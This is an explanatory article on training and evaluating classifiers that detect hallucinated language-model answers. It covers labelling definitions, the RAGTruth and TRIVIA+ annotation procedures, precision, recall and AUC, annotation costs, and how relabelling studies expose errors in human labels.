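# Hallucination detectors trained on labelled examples: how text classifiers learn to separate truthful from hallucinated answers

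## What does a hallucination classifier decide, and from what?

A language model hallucinates when it produces a statement that is false or that its source text does not support. Such statements usually read as smoothly as the true ones around them, so style is little help in detecting them. A hallucination classifier is a second model trained to detect them, using outputs that people or software have labelled as truthful or hallucinated. It then assigns the same labels to unchecked outputs. The system's operator can use those labels to withhold an answer, send it to a human reviewer, or choose whichever of two drafts appears to have fewer hallucinations.

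*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical example. A user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. The model receives the question and passages retrieved by a search, and must base its answer on those passages, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to one passage, 3D scans give good pictures between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer recommends an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". A human annotator marked the quoted words as conflicting with the source.

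The model gave the passage's range for good pictures as the range for the best ones. Both numbers in the marked phrase appear in the passage, and the advice is plausible. A program that looked for unfamiliar words or numbers would miss the error. A reader can find it by comparing two sentences closely, without knowing any obstetrics. Other parts of the answer match the passage, such as the advice to wait until at least week 17 to learn the baby's sex.

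A hallucination classifier can be written as a function f(q, s, a) of the question q, the source text s and the answer a. It usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that a hallucination is more likely. The operator chooses a threshold and flags every answer that scores above it. Other classifiers return the hallucinated words themselves, including one that Niu and colleagues trained from Llama-2-13B, an open language model from Meta. The inputs depend on the task. For a news summary, s is the article and q is an instruction to summarise. When a chatbot answers without a source text, the classifier has only q, a and whatever it learned in training.

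### Unfaithful or false

"Unsupported" and "false" are different faults, so a classifier trained to find unsupported claims may miss false ones. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) give a formula for each fault in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They treat an answer a as a set of claims c and compare each claim with a reference R. In their experiments, R is a short list of correct answers from a quiz dataset; in RAG, it is the source text. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts the claim. In both formulas, the value 1 marks a hallucination.

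An answer is faithful if the source text supports every claim in it. A single claim without support is enough to make it unfaithful:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if, for some claim c in a, R ⊭ c; otherwise 0

An answer is factually correct if it contains no false claim about the world. Here a missing source does no harm, and the answer fails only through a contradiction or an untrue specific:

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if, for some claim c in a, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is verifiable and not true; otherwise 0

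The test checks only concrete, verifiable details such as dates, names and numbers. "I am not sure" contains none of these, so it counts as factually correct even if it doesn't help the user.

Suppose the question is the capital of France and the reference consists of the one word "Paris". Four answers show how the formulas behave:

| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 1 | 1 |
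| Paris, founded in 1887 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | 1 | 0 |

The reference, "Paris", supports the last answer's claim about the capital but not its claim about the Seine, so R ⊭ c holds for the second claim and y_faith = 1. That claim would make y_fact = 1 only if it contradicted the reference or were false. It is true and doesn't contradict "Paris", so y_fact = 0. A correct answer with a correct extra detail can therefore count as a hallucination under y_faith but not y_fact.

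The labels can also disagree in the opposite direction, when the source is wrong. An answer that repeats a passage's mistaken date is faithful but factually false. If a model silently corrects the date, the new date is factually correct in the strict sense, which depends only on the world. But y_fact is still 1, because the formula counts any contradiction of R as an error. This rule is reasonable when R is a quiz answer and riskier when R is a passage from the open web.

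Which definition to use depends on the product. Niu and colleagues chose faithfulness, so their annotators marked claims that were missing from the source passages, even if they might be true. They reasoned that language models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their stored knowledge goes out of date, and that RAG systems are usually instructed not to go beyond the sources. The annotators also tagged the marked spans that might be true. These made up 13.5% of marked spans overall and, by the paper's counts, about 29% of those in question answering. A classifier trained on these labels will correctly flag some true statements as unfaithful. This definition leads to mistakes when someone assumes that flagged statements are false, or when automatic labelling applies faithfulness in a dataset meant to measure factual correctness.

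When a model answers from memory, factual correctness is the only one of the two that applies, and strong models still get facts wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual questions from many fields that penalizes wrong guesses but not declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it on new models. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a hallucination rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. The firm's benchmark page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that got 60 of 100 questions right and had a rate of 59% would therefore give about 24 wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of only 4%, so not every current model guesses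 this much.

### Contradictions, additions and marked words

A claim can lack support because the source contradicts it or because the source doesn't mention it. Much of the literature calls the first an intrinsic hallucination and the second an extrinsic one. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, illustrate both with a question about the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that names Charles Dickens contradicts the source. A model that names the right author and mentions that she completed the manuscript in 1797 adds a detail that isn't in the source but may still be accurate.

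Niu and colleagues use the plainer names "conflict" and "baseless information". In one example of conflict, a news report describes about 500 injured people reaching Kathmandu for treatment, most of them by road, but the summary describes them as airlifted. In an example of baseless information, a restaurant's data record lists takeout, but the generated description lists takeout and delivery. Niu and colleagues also grade each error as evident or subtle, though these grades are open to dispute. For example, a customer mentioned an "amazing happy hour", the model described a happy hour every day from 4 pm to 7 pm, and the paper grades this invention as subtle.

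Baseless information was much more common than contradiction in the corpus, especially in question answering. A classifier can detect a contradiction by comparing the claim with the sentence or data field it conflicts with, but to detect baseless information it has to establish that nothing in the whole source supports the claim, even in different words.

Labels also differ in how much text they cover. A response-level label applies to the whole answer, so one bad claim makes the ultrasound answer hallucinated. Span-level labels mark the exact words at fault. The responses that Niu and colleagues collected average 131 words, and a response-level label doesn't show a reader where in those words the problem lies. Of those responses, 43% contain at least one marked span.

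Span-level scoring is also stricter than response-level scoring. Niu and colleagues compare the classifier's spans with the human ones character by character. Suppose a classifier marks only "between 20 and 32 weeks" in the ultrasound answer. At the response level it is fully correct, because the answer is hallucinated and the classifier flagged it. At the span level it has found only 23 of the 58 characters that the annotator marked, or 40%, even though a reader would see at once what was wrong.

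### Counting hits and misses

The usual measures all come from comparing the classifier's labels with the reference labels. Take 1,000 answers, 400 of them hallucinated, and a classifier with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Truthful | 100 | 500 | 600 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly hallucinated: 320 of 420, or 76%. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the classifier flags: 320 of 400, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

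F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of 78%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier with excellent recall but very poor precision cannot get a high F1. The invented figures are close to those of Niu and colleagues' classifier, which reached 76.9% precision, 80.7% recall and 78.7% F1 at the response level.

An F1 score is hard to interpret without the share of hallucinated answers in the test data. A program that flagged all 1,000 answers would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 40% and an F1 of 57%, so a useful classifier has to score above 57% here. The share of hallucinated answers also varies widely between generators, the models whose answers are being checked. In the corpus of Niu and colleagues, it ranges from about 14% of responses for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. If the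 classifier in the table still caught 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged one truthful answer in six, its precision would be about 90% at a share of 66%. At a share of 14%, its precision would be about 44%, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

Precision, recall and F1 also depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations and raises more false alarms. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. If three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two truthful ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives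 0.5. Unlike precision, AUC doesn't change with the share of hallucinated answers, which makes it convenient for comparing results across datasets. But AUC measures only how well the classifier ranks answers, so a classifier with a high AUC can still perform badly at the threshold its operator chose.

All of these measures are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. If the labels mark unfaithful answers, a recall of 80% means that the classifier caught 80% of the answers labelled unfaithful. It doesn't measure how many false statements the classifier missed.

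### Other ways to detect hallucinations

Trained text classifiers are one of several ways to detect hallucinations. An LLM judge is a general language model that follows a written instruction and needs no special training. Niu and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the source and the response and had it list the hallucinated words. Repeated sampling checks whether details change from one attempt to the next, as invented ones tend to. In SelfCheckGPT, as Niu and colleagues tested it, the generator answers the same prompt three more times and another model checks the original answer against the new ones. Probes are small classifiers that read the generator's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. Companies that sell only a model's text output do not give access to these activations. Alansari and Luqman note that methods based on a model's uncertainty often fail when the model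 is confidently wrong, and that comparing samples has trouble detecting subtle factual errors. They consider methods that learn from examples accurate but dependent on high-quality annotated data.

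## How do people label hallucinations, and what does it cost?

Training a hallucination classifier requires thousands of labelled answers. The most careful way to label them is to pay people to compare each answer with its source text and mark whatever the source doesn't support. Two datasets built this way, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, come with detailed accounts of the procedure. Their labels indicate whether an answer is faithful to its source, not whether it is factually correct.

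### RAGTruth: marking the wrong words

Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses by giving the same 2,965 inputs to six models, which were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The inputs included 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and each question came with three retrieved passages. Another 1,033 were Yelp records of restaurants and nightlife businesses, from which the models wrote an overview of each business. The remaining 943 were news articles to summarise. The prompts were ordinary requests, and the one for questions told the model to rely strictly on the passages and to admit when they didn't contain the answer. The errors in the corpus are therefore natural hallucinations, meaning mistakes that a model made while trying to answer normally.

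The annotators came from a professional vendor, held a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a similar field, and earned $25 an hour. Each labelling page showed one source text and the six responses to it. The annotator marked the unsupported words and classed each span as either conflict or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. Evident conflicts, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, are quick to check. Subtle conflicts shift the meaning of the source. In one example, a reviewer complained that finding a table was a hassle because the restaurant is always crowded, and the model wrote that the restaurant "is located in a crowded area". Two annotators labelled every response independently, and a third review followed when their labels differed considerably, though Niu and colleagues don't say how large the difference had to be.

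Some labels depended on a rule more than on careful reading. Besides "implicit_true", the tag for unsupported details that might be true, the annotators used "due_to_null" for gaps in the Yelp records. A field such as outdoor seating can be true, false or null, and null means unknown. Models often treated null as false and wrote, for instance, that a restaurant had no outdoor seating. The annotators marked such statements as baseless information and tagged them so that anyone who prefers a more lenient rule can remove them. These spans make up 1,642 of the 14,289 in the corpus (about 11%), but 209 of GPT-4's 354 in the business overviews, so the lenient rule would remove more than half of GPT-4's marked errors in that task.

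### TRIVIA+: voting on sentences

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, labelled whole sentences, a coarser unit, and collected more votes on each one. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers to questions about web passages, Wikipedia articles and medical documents. The answers come from Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a larger commercial model that the researchers could not name for legal reasons.

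Annotators labelled each sentence "supported" if the source confirmed it, "contradicted" if the source refuted it, and "not mentioned" if the source did neither. A fourth label, "supplementary", covered remarks that don't bear on the question, such as a statement that the answer is based on the model's understanding of the article. Supported and supplementary sentences count as faithful, and the other two kinds as unfaithful.

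Much of the guidance covers cases where sensible readers could disagree about the label. One answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article leaves out his first name and job. The correct label is "not mentioned", and annotators aren't allowed to check the claim with a web search, although they may look up general terms. Another answer gives a share price for "today, August 08, 2024", but the article's timestamp is August 1, so the label is "contradicted". An answer that repeats a plainly wrong statement from the article is labelled "supported".

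Eighteen people did the labelling after two rounds of training, during which the researchers audited their work. At the end of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time, which is why Chen and colleagues collected several votes. In the first round of labelling, which covered a third of the data, each sample started with two votes. If the two disagreed, two more people voted. If fewer than three of the four agreed, another two people voted, for a maximum of six. Before the second round, the team removed several weak annotators, and each sample in that round was labelled by three of the remaining ones.

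The whole answer then gets the label of its least faithful sentence. In the paper's worked example, the source describes the Battle of Gettysburg but gives no casualty figure. The first and last sentences of the model's three-sentence answer match the source, but the second puts the casualties at over 50,000. That sentence is labelled "not mentioned", so the whole answer is unfaithful. Longer answers are therefore more likely to be labelled unfaithful. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of containing an unsupported claim, 27% of three-sentence answers and 65% of ten-sentence answers would be unfaithful. In TRIVIA+, 1,123 answers, or 35%, were labelled unfaithful.

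### Finding weak annotators without an answer key

To decide whom to remove, Chen and colleagues used a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates how often each annotator errs when nobody knows the correct labels. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cas label ten sentences as faithful or unfaithful, with this (invented) pattern of votes:

| Number of sentences | Votes |
|---|---|
| 2 | All three agree |
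| 1 | Ann disagrees with Ben and Cas |
| 3 | Ben disagrees with Ann and Cas |
| 4 | Cas disagrees with Ann and Ben |

The calculation starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. By that standard, Ann is right on 90% of the sentences, Ben on 70% and Cas on 60%. The next step uses these rates to reconsider every sentence. Take the one that Ann called unfaithful and the others called faithful, and suppose that both labels were equally likely beforehand. If the sentence is unfaithful, Ann was right and the other two were wrong:

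unfaithful: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108

faithful: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042

The probability that the sentence is unfaithful is 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.042), or 72%. Ann's single vote now outweighs the other two. After doing the same calculation for all ten sentences, the model scores the annotators again, against the new probabilities. Ann scores 89%, Ben 64% and Cas 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Cas had scored higher against the majority vote because Cas's own votes helped form the majorities. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

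The full model keeps separate error rates for each true label, because one annotator may miss errors while another marks too many. Write θ_j(v | t) for the chance that annotator j votes v when the true label is t, and π_t for the overall share of label t. Then:

P(t | votes) ∝ π_t × θ_1(v_1 | t) × θ_2(v_2 | t) × …

Multiplying the terms assumes that, for a given true label, annotators err independently. If most of them miss the same subtle hallucinations, a careful annotator who marks them will look unreliable, and the project may wrongly remove that person.

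Discarding weak work also costs money, because researchers still have to pay the people who did it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports costs for a different task, labelling "they" as singular or plural. Crowdworkers' labels cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable examples once the researchers kept only the better workers' responses.

### What the labels cost

Niu and colleagues report the hourly wage but not the hours. Assume that one person needs three minutes to read and mark one response. Two readings of the whole corpus then cost:

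17,790 responses × 2 readings × 3 minutes = 106,740 minutes, or about 1,780 hours

1,780 hours × $25 = $44,500

This comes to $2.50 per response, before any third reviews, training time or vendor's fees.

The three minutes are an assumption, and the true figure could be higher or lower. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) timed 40 people as they corrected false statements in Chinese answers. The participants took about 61 minutes for 15 answers, or four minutes each. But they had to look facts up, whereas RAGTruth's annotators had the source text on the page and could use one reading of it for six responses.

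*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower estimate, roughly $3,000 for labelling the question answering part of RAGTruth. At three minutes per reading, that part would have cost about $14,800, so the lower figure implies 36 seconds per reading. An annotator would have to read a 119-word answer and a sixth of a 243-word source in that time, at about 260 words a minute, without stopping to compare or mark anything. That is probably too fast for careful work, so the $3,000 estimate gives a floor of about $9,000 for the whole corpus.

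Hallucination labels cost more than simpler judgements about text. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, human labels cost 8.3 cents each. A hallucination label that takes three minutes of reading at $25 an hour costs $1.25, or 15 times as much. The TikTok annotators earned about $12 an hour, which explains a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about seven comes from their spending less time on each label, roughly 25 seconds per comment.

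 Wages also vary by place. Liu and colleagues paid their participants in China about $5.50 for the hour, nearly double the local minimum.

### Why better generators make labels dearer

A classifier needs examples of hallucinations to learn from, and a good generator produces few of them. The annotators still have to read all the clean answers in between:

cost per hallucinated example = cost per labelled answer / share of answers that are hallucinated

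RAGTruth's question answering part shows how much this matters. The last row uses the assumed $2.50 per answer.

| | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers out of 989 | 48 | 510 |
| Share | 4.9% | 51.6% |
| Answers to label for 1,000 hallucinated ones | about 20,600 | about 1,940 |
| Cost | about $51,500 | about $4,850 |

This version of GPT-4 dates from 2023. If a newer generator made errors in 1% of its answers, finding 1,000 answers with errors would require labelling 100,000 answers and cost $250,000.

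Collecting errors from weaker models is an obvious way to save money, since they make more of them, and a corpus with several generators will draw most of its errors from the weaker ones by default. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a third of RAGTruth's responses but only 807 of its 7,664 hallucinated ones, about one in ten. A classifier trained on the corpus therefore learns mostly from the mistakes of Llama 2 and Mistral. In TRIVIA+, annotators similarly found 18% of the commercial model's answers unfaithful, compared with 41% for Gemma and 43% for Mixtral.

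### Long sources, expert subjects and exact spans

Longer sources take more time to read. The average source has about 1,300 characters in RAGTruth's question answering part and 9,300 in TRIVIA+, where the longest has 94,000. At 250 words a minute, the average TRIVIA+ source takes about six minutes to read and the longest about an hour, before any checking. To limit the work for RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues chose questions about daily life, kept three passages for each and used only eight fields of the business records. As a result, a classifier trained on their labels learns from few long or technical sources. For *LongNovel* (2026), a dataset of summaries of novels, two language-technology researchers labelled the hallucinations themselves, with no strict time limit.

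Specialised subjects need annotators who know them. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal tasks, took two experts 21 days at four to six hours a day, roughly 170 to 250 hours in total. At RAGTruth's wage that would cost $4,250 to $6,250, and legal experts usually charge more. Knowledge of the subject also affects how many errors people find. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants from outside computer science, mostly from the humanities, deleted about 25% more text as false than the computer scientists did. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because many of the questions were about history and art. Only 15 participants came from outside computer science, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

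Annotators who mark spans must also decide where each error begins and ends. For the same mistake, one may mark a noun, another the whole phrase and a third the sentence. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having people rewrite the answer until it was correct, then counting whatever they deleted as hallucinated. They compared the results with existing span labels for the same 150 answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in 14 languages. When they counted only text that at least half the annotators had marked or deleted, rewriting gave an average of 269 hallucinated tokens (words or pieces of words), against 195 for span marking.

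Some of that increase may come from false alarms. In one example, a model wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or. The participant corrected the title and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so the deleted sentence was true but irrelevant to the corrected answer.

### Ways to save, and the bias they bring in

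One way to reduce labelling costs is to label only answers that are likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues compared the commercial model's answers with known correct answers using ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, and kept questions where the score was below 0.1. The paper acknowledges that this filter may leave out subtle errors, where an answer uses nearly all the right words but gets one detail wrong. Chen and colleagues also tested whether answers with less overlap were easier to classify, and found little difference between scores below 0.01 and scores from 0.01 to 0.1. Both groups are below the cut-off, so the comparison can't show how well detectors would do on the answers that the filter removed. Filtering also raises the share of hallucinated answers above its natural level, which makes a classifier's precision look better than it would be in use.

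Adding votes only when annotators disagree saves money on easy cases. If every annotator is right 77% of the time, there are only two labels and errors are independent, two annotators agree on about 65% of cases. Under the two-four-six scheme, the average case then needs about three votes, and the final label is right about 90% of the time if a coin toss settles the remaining ties. Three votes on every case would give 87%, and six would give 92% at twice the price. Real errors are not independent, however. When two people both overlook an invented detail, they agree and the case gets no further votes, which biases the labels towards "faithful".

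A language model can also suggest errors for people to confirm or reject. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, did this with a set of summaries that earlier annotators had checked. They first turned the existing explanations into a list of separate errors. Then they prompted GPT-4o to list as many further errors as it could, even if many were false alarms, and reviewed its suggestions by hand. The number of errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and some of the new ones were in summaries where the earlier annotators had found no errors.

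People found more errors with this help, but there is less evidence that it saves time. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who checked facts with GPT-4o took 61.1 minutes, and people who used Google took 61.8. However, the GPT-4o group used the model to look things up, not to suggest possible errors.

Reviewers who work from a model's suggestions can miss whatever the model missed. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that language models, including GPT-4o, most often overlook details that are true but absent from the source. Labels made with GPT-4o's help are therefore likely to miss some of these errors, and a later test of GPT-4o on the same labels will overstate its accuracy. The team also dropped 181 examples that they couldn't settle. In one, a summary described an astronaut leaving the space station, where the source had only "the time came for his departure". Removing such cases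 makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the dataset easier than real use, where a classifier has to give an answer.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, used a language model to choose which existing labels to recheck. They compared the model's verdicts with the original labels on 2,675 RAGTruth responses, and two of the researchers independently reviewed the 1,546 where the two disagreed. They kept the other 1,129 labels after a check of 70 found more than 98% correct. This reduced the number of responses to review by about 42%. But the sample was small, and even one mistake in 70 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%, or nearly 90 wrong labels among the 1,129.

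Help from a model can also weaken a quality check. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated span labels on solutions to maths, science and coding problems, with Gemini-3.1-Pro helping them to verify their judgements. The average scores were 4.63 out of 5 for maths and science and 4.55 for code. These scores are weaker evidence than unaided ratings would be, because the model's mistakes may resemble those in the labels.

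*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) used only human annotators, because automated help might introduce noise and bias. They labelled 800 answers from real conversations, and a lead annotator settled disagreements. At $2.50 per answer, a dataset of that size would cost about $2,000. That is affordable for a test set, but a training set as large as RAGTruth would cost more than 20 times as much.

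## How far can the human labels be trusted?

Niu and colleagues report that the two annotators who labelled each RAGTruth response agreed on 91.8% of the response-level labels and 78.8% of the span-level ones. The span-level figure is probably lower partly because annotators disagreed about where an error begins and ends.

The response-level figure is high even after a correction for luck. About 43% of the responses contain a marked hallucination, so two people who handed out labels at random in that proportion would agree on 0.43² + 0.57², or 51%, of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from that level towards perfect agreement:

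κ = (0.918 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.83

Agreement between annotators doesn't make a label correct, because two people can overlook the same error. RAGTruth's annotators marked errors in only 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers to questions. Two people who skimmed all 989 and marked nothing would agree with each other every time, and their labels would match the published ones in 95% of cases.

Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures for TRIVIA+ suggest that annotators sometimes make the same mistakes. They report an accuracy of 77% for one annotator and 89% for two who agree. With only two possible labels and independent errors, two who agreed would be right 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²), or 92%, of the time. Shared mistakes would explain why the measured figure is slightly lower. The final labels combine more votes and are probably more accurate.

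Untrained workers can be wrong even when they all agree. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to judge whether 400 texts were consistent with a source, with three workers per text. The workers agreed barely more often than chance (kappa = 0.07). Of the texts that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original dataset and the researchers' corrected labels. RAGTruth's annotators were better qualified and agreed far more often, so their error rate is probably much lower.

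### What second readings found

Blue Guardrails later relabelled 408 question-answering and summarisation responses from RAGTruth to make RAGTruth++. According to Yu and colleagues, two annotators reviewed the responses independently, and the number of spans marked as errors rose from 86 to 865.

The increase from 0.2 to 2.1 spans per response probably doesn't hold for the whole corpus. RAGTruth's question-answering and summarisation parts average 0.43 spans per response, twice as many as these 408 responses had before the re-annotation, so the selection seems to have started with unusually few marked errors. A span count also rises when an annotator splits one long error into several short ones. Blue Guardrails, the company behind the new labels, also has a commercial interest, since its *Hallucination Detection Comparison* covers seven detection tools, including its own.

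Yu and colleagues rechecked the labels in RAGTruth's test portion with a language model's help, producing a larger set called RAGTruth-Enhance. Two researchers reviewed the disputed labels and discussed their differences, leaving fewer than 0.5% of the cases unsettled.

The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the old ones and 3.1 times as many marked spans. The reviewers found errors in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked nothing. If the reviewers cleared none of the responses originally marked as hallucinated, the number of hallucinated responses rose from about 990 (37%) to about 1,670 (62%).

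Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 added spans by kind:

| Kind of error | Share of added spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6% | The source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter another; the response calls it a "common route" for people joining a terrorist group |
| Numerical or logical error | 25.4% | An illness affected 95 passengers and 5 crew; the response has 100 passengers and 5 crew |
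| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% | The source says a fraternity would have to establish damages in court; the response says it cannot show financial harm |
| Outside knowledge | 8.1% | The source names a plaintiff "Joe Doe"; the response has "John Doe" |
| Other | 10.3% | |

Peisakhovsky and colleagues found a similar gap when they rechecked older summaries with GPT-4o's help. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled error-free, 128 contained at least one error. The reviewers couldn't settle another 88, which left 284 (57%) that were clearly error-free. To check the procedure, two people labelled 150 examples separately and agreed on 88% of their judgements.

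### Are the new errors real?

A language model chose which RAGTruth-Enhance responses to review, so the count could be too high if the reviewers tended to accept its verdicts. The model flagged 1,546 responses, and Yu and colleagues report that the same number have different labels in the new version. Taken literally, this means the reviewers changed the label of every response the model flagged.

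When models flagged human labels as wrong in comparable projects, reviewers rejected many of the flags. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four language models compare 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets with their source documents. When a model contradicted the human label, three LLM judges examined its reasoning, and all three approved it in 344 cases. Two researchers then reviewed these cases, spending about four minutes on each. They decided that the human label was wrong in 117 cases (34%) and the model in 68 (20%). The other 159 (46%) were open to more than one reading.

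Nahum and colleagues used a stricter procedure. They sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets, covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases, and had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 label them. Where the models' label differed from the original, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either label. They agreed with the models on 28% of these examples in the paraphrase dataset and 62% in the dialogue dataset, with the other two datasets in between. Overall, they found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The true rates may be higher, because nobody rechecked the examples where the models' label matched the original.

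If blind reviewers had upheld the 676 newly flagged RAGTruth responses at the rates that Nahum and colleagues found, about 190 to 420 would remain, and the factor of 1.68 would fall to roughly 1.2 to 1.4.

RAGTruth also supplied 100 of the statements that Seo and colleagues checked, 50 labelled supported and 50 unsupported. After the review, 50 were supported, 43 unsupported and 7 ambiguous. At least as many statements therefore moved from unsupported to supported as in the other direction, so the check gives no sign that RAGTruth's annotators missed errors more often than they raised false alarms. But the sample is small and consists of single statements. If annotators missed an error in one sentence out of 20, a sample of 50 supported sentences would contain only two or three such errors, while about a quarter of otherwise clean six-sentence responses would contain at least one.

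The count may also have risen because the new reviewers applied the standard more strictly, although the standard itself is in principle unchanged. Niu and colleagues already counted unsupported details that might be true, and their definition of subtle baseless information includes "inferred details, insights, or sentiments". Careful readers can disagree about generalisations and inferences, which make up 56% of the added spans. There is less room to disagree about numerical and logical errors, and the 900 added spans of that kind alone would raise the original count of about 1,700 by more than half.

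So RAGTruth's annotators probably missed many errors, although the factor of 1.68 may overstate how many. When RAGTruth's labels are used to score a classifier, correctly flagging a missed error counts as a false alarm. Suppose that the RAGTruth-Enhance labels are all correct and that the original ones contain no false alarms. A perfect classifier scored against the original labels would then have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 1/1.68, or 60%, which gives an F1 of 75%. The classifier that Niu and colleagues trained has an F1 of 78.7%. On these assumptions, it scores higher than a perfect classifier would because it flags mainly the errors that the original annotators noticed. If the factor were 1.3, a perfect classifier would have an F1 of 87%.

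### Corrected labels change the rankings

Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 wrong labels and moved the 159 ambiguous statements into a separate set, GrayFacts. They called the resulting test set, without the ambiguous statements, ClearFacts. Seo's team compared detectors on the data before and after these changes using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. Nahum and colleagues compared nine models by AUC on the original and corrected labels in their own data.

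| Study and measure | Detector | Original labels | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues, macro F1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1st → 1st |
| | o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd → 2nd |
| | MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd → 5th |
| Nahum and colleagues, AUC | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd → 1st |
| | DeBERTa, already trained on NLI | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st → 2nd |
| | DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd → 8th |

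The general language models in the table are now old, but the pattern is still relevant to trained classifiers. When the test labels changed, MiniCheck and the two DeBERTa models, which had learned from labelled examples, all did worse relative to general models that hadn't been trained for the task. Nahum and colleagues had trained the DeBERTa models on other examples from the same four datasets, with the original labels, so these models had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Under the original test labels, those mistakes counted as correct answers.

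Some of the general models' gains come from the way the researchers looked for errors. In Nahum and colleagues' study, only labels disputed by GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could change, so every correction turned a mistake by that pair into a correct answer. Llama 3 did not help choose the disputed labels, and its AUC still rose from 0.75 to 0.86, though it may often agree with GPT-4. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had helped to find errors from their comparison. However, one of those was o3-mini, which comes from the same company as o1 and may judge similarly.

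The GrayFacts scores don't show which detector handles ambiguous statements best, because a statement could enter the set only if a language model had contradicted its label. MiniCheck scored 30.9, Llama 3.1 8B 13.5 and the much stronger o1 9.4, while guessing would give around 50. The scores are this low because of how the statements were selected.

Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their overall figure of about 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the full datasets. They had already removed about 45% of the statements as unverifiable or copied from the document. They then balanced the two labels and didn't inspect every remaining statement.

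### Do annotators miss errors or invent them?

When the two researchers on Nahum's team disagreed on how to label a disputed example, they discussed it and could change their labels. Of these changes, 69.3% were from consistent to inconsistent, usually because one researcher had found an error the other missed. Most of the label changes in RAGTruth-Enhance and in the summaries that Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked also came from missed errors.

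Annotators also raise false alarms. In one of the dialogue examples, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original annotators labelled the response "She is the nominee in 2016" inconsistent. False alarms outnumbered missed errors in the data that Seo and colleagues corrected, with at least 20 more statements moving from unsupported to supported than in the other direction.

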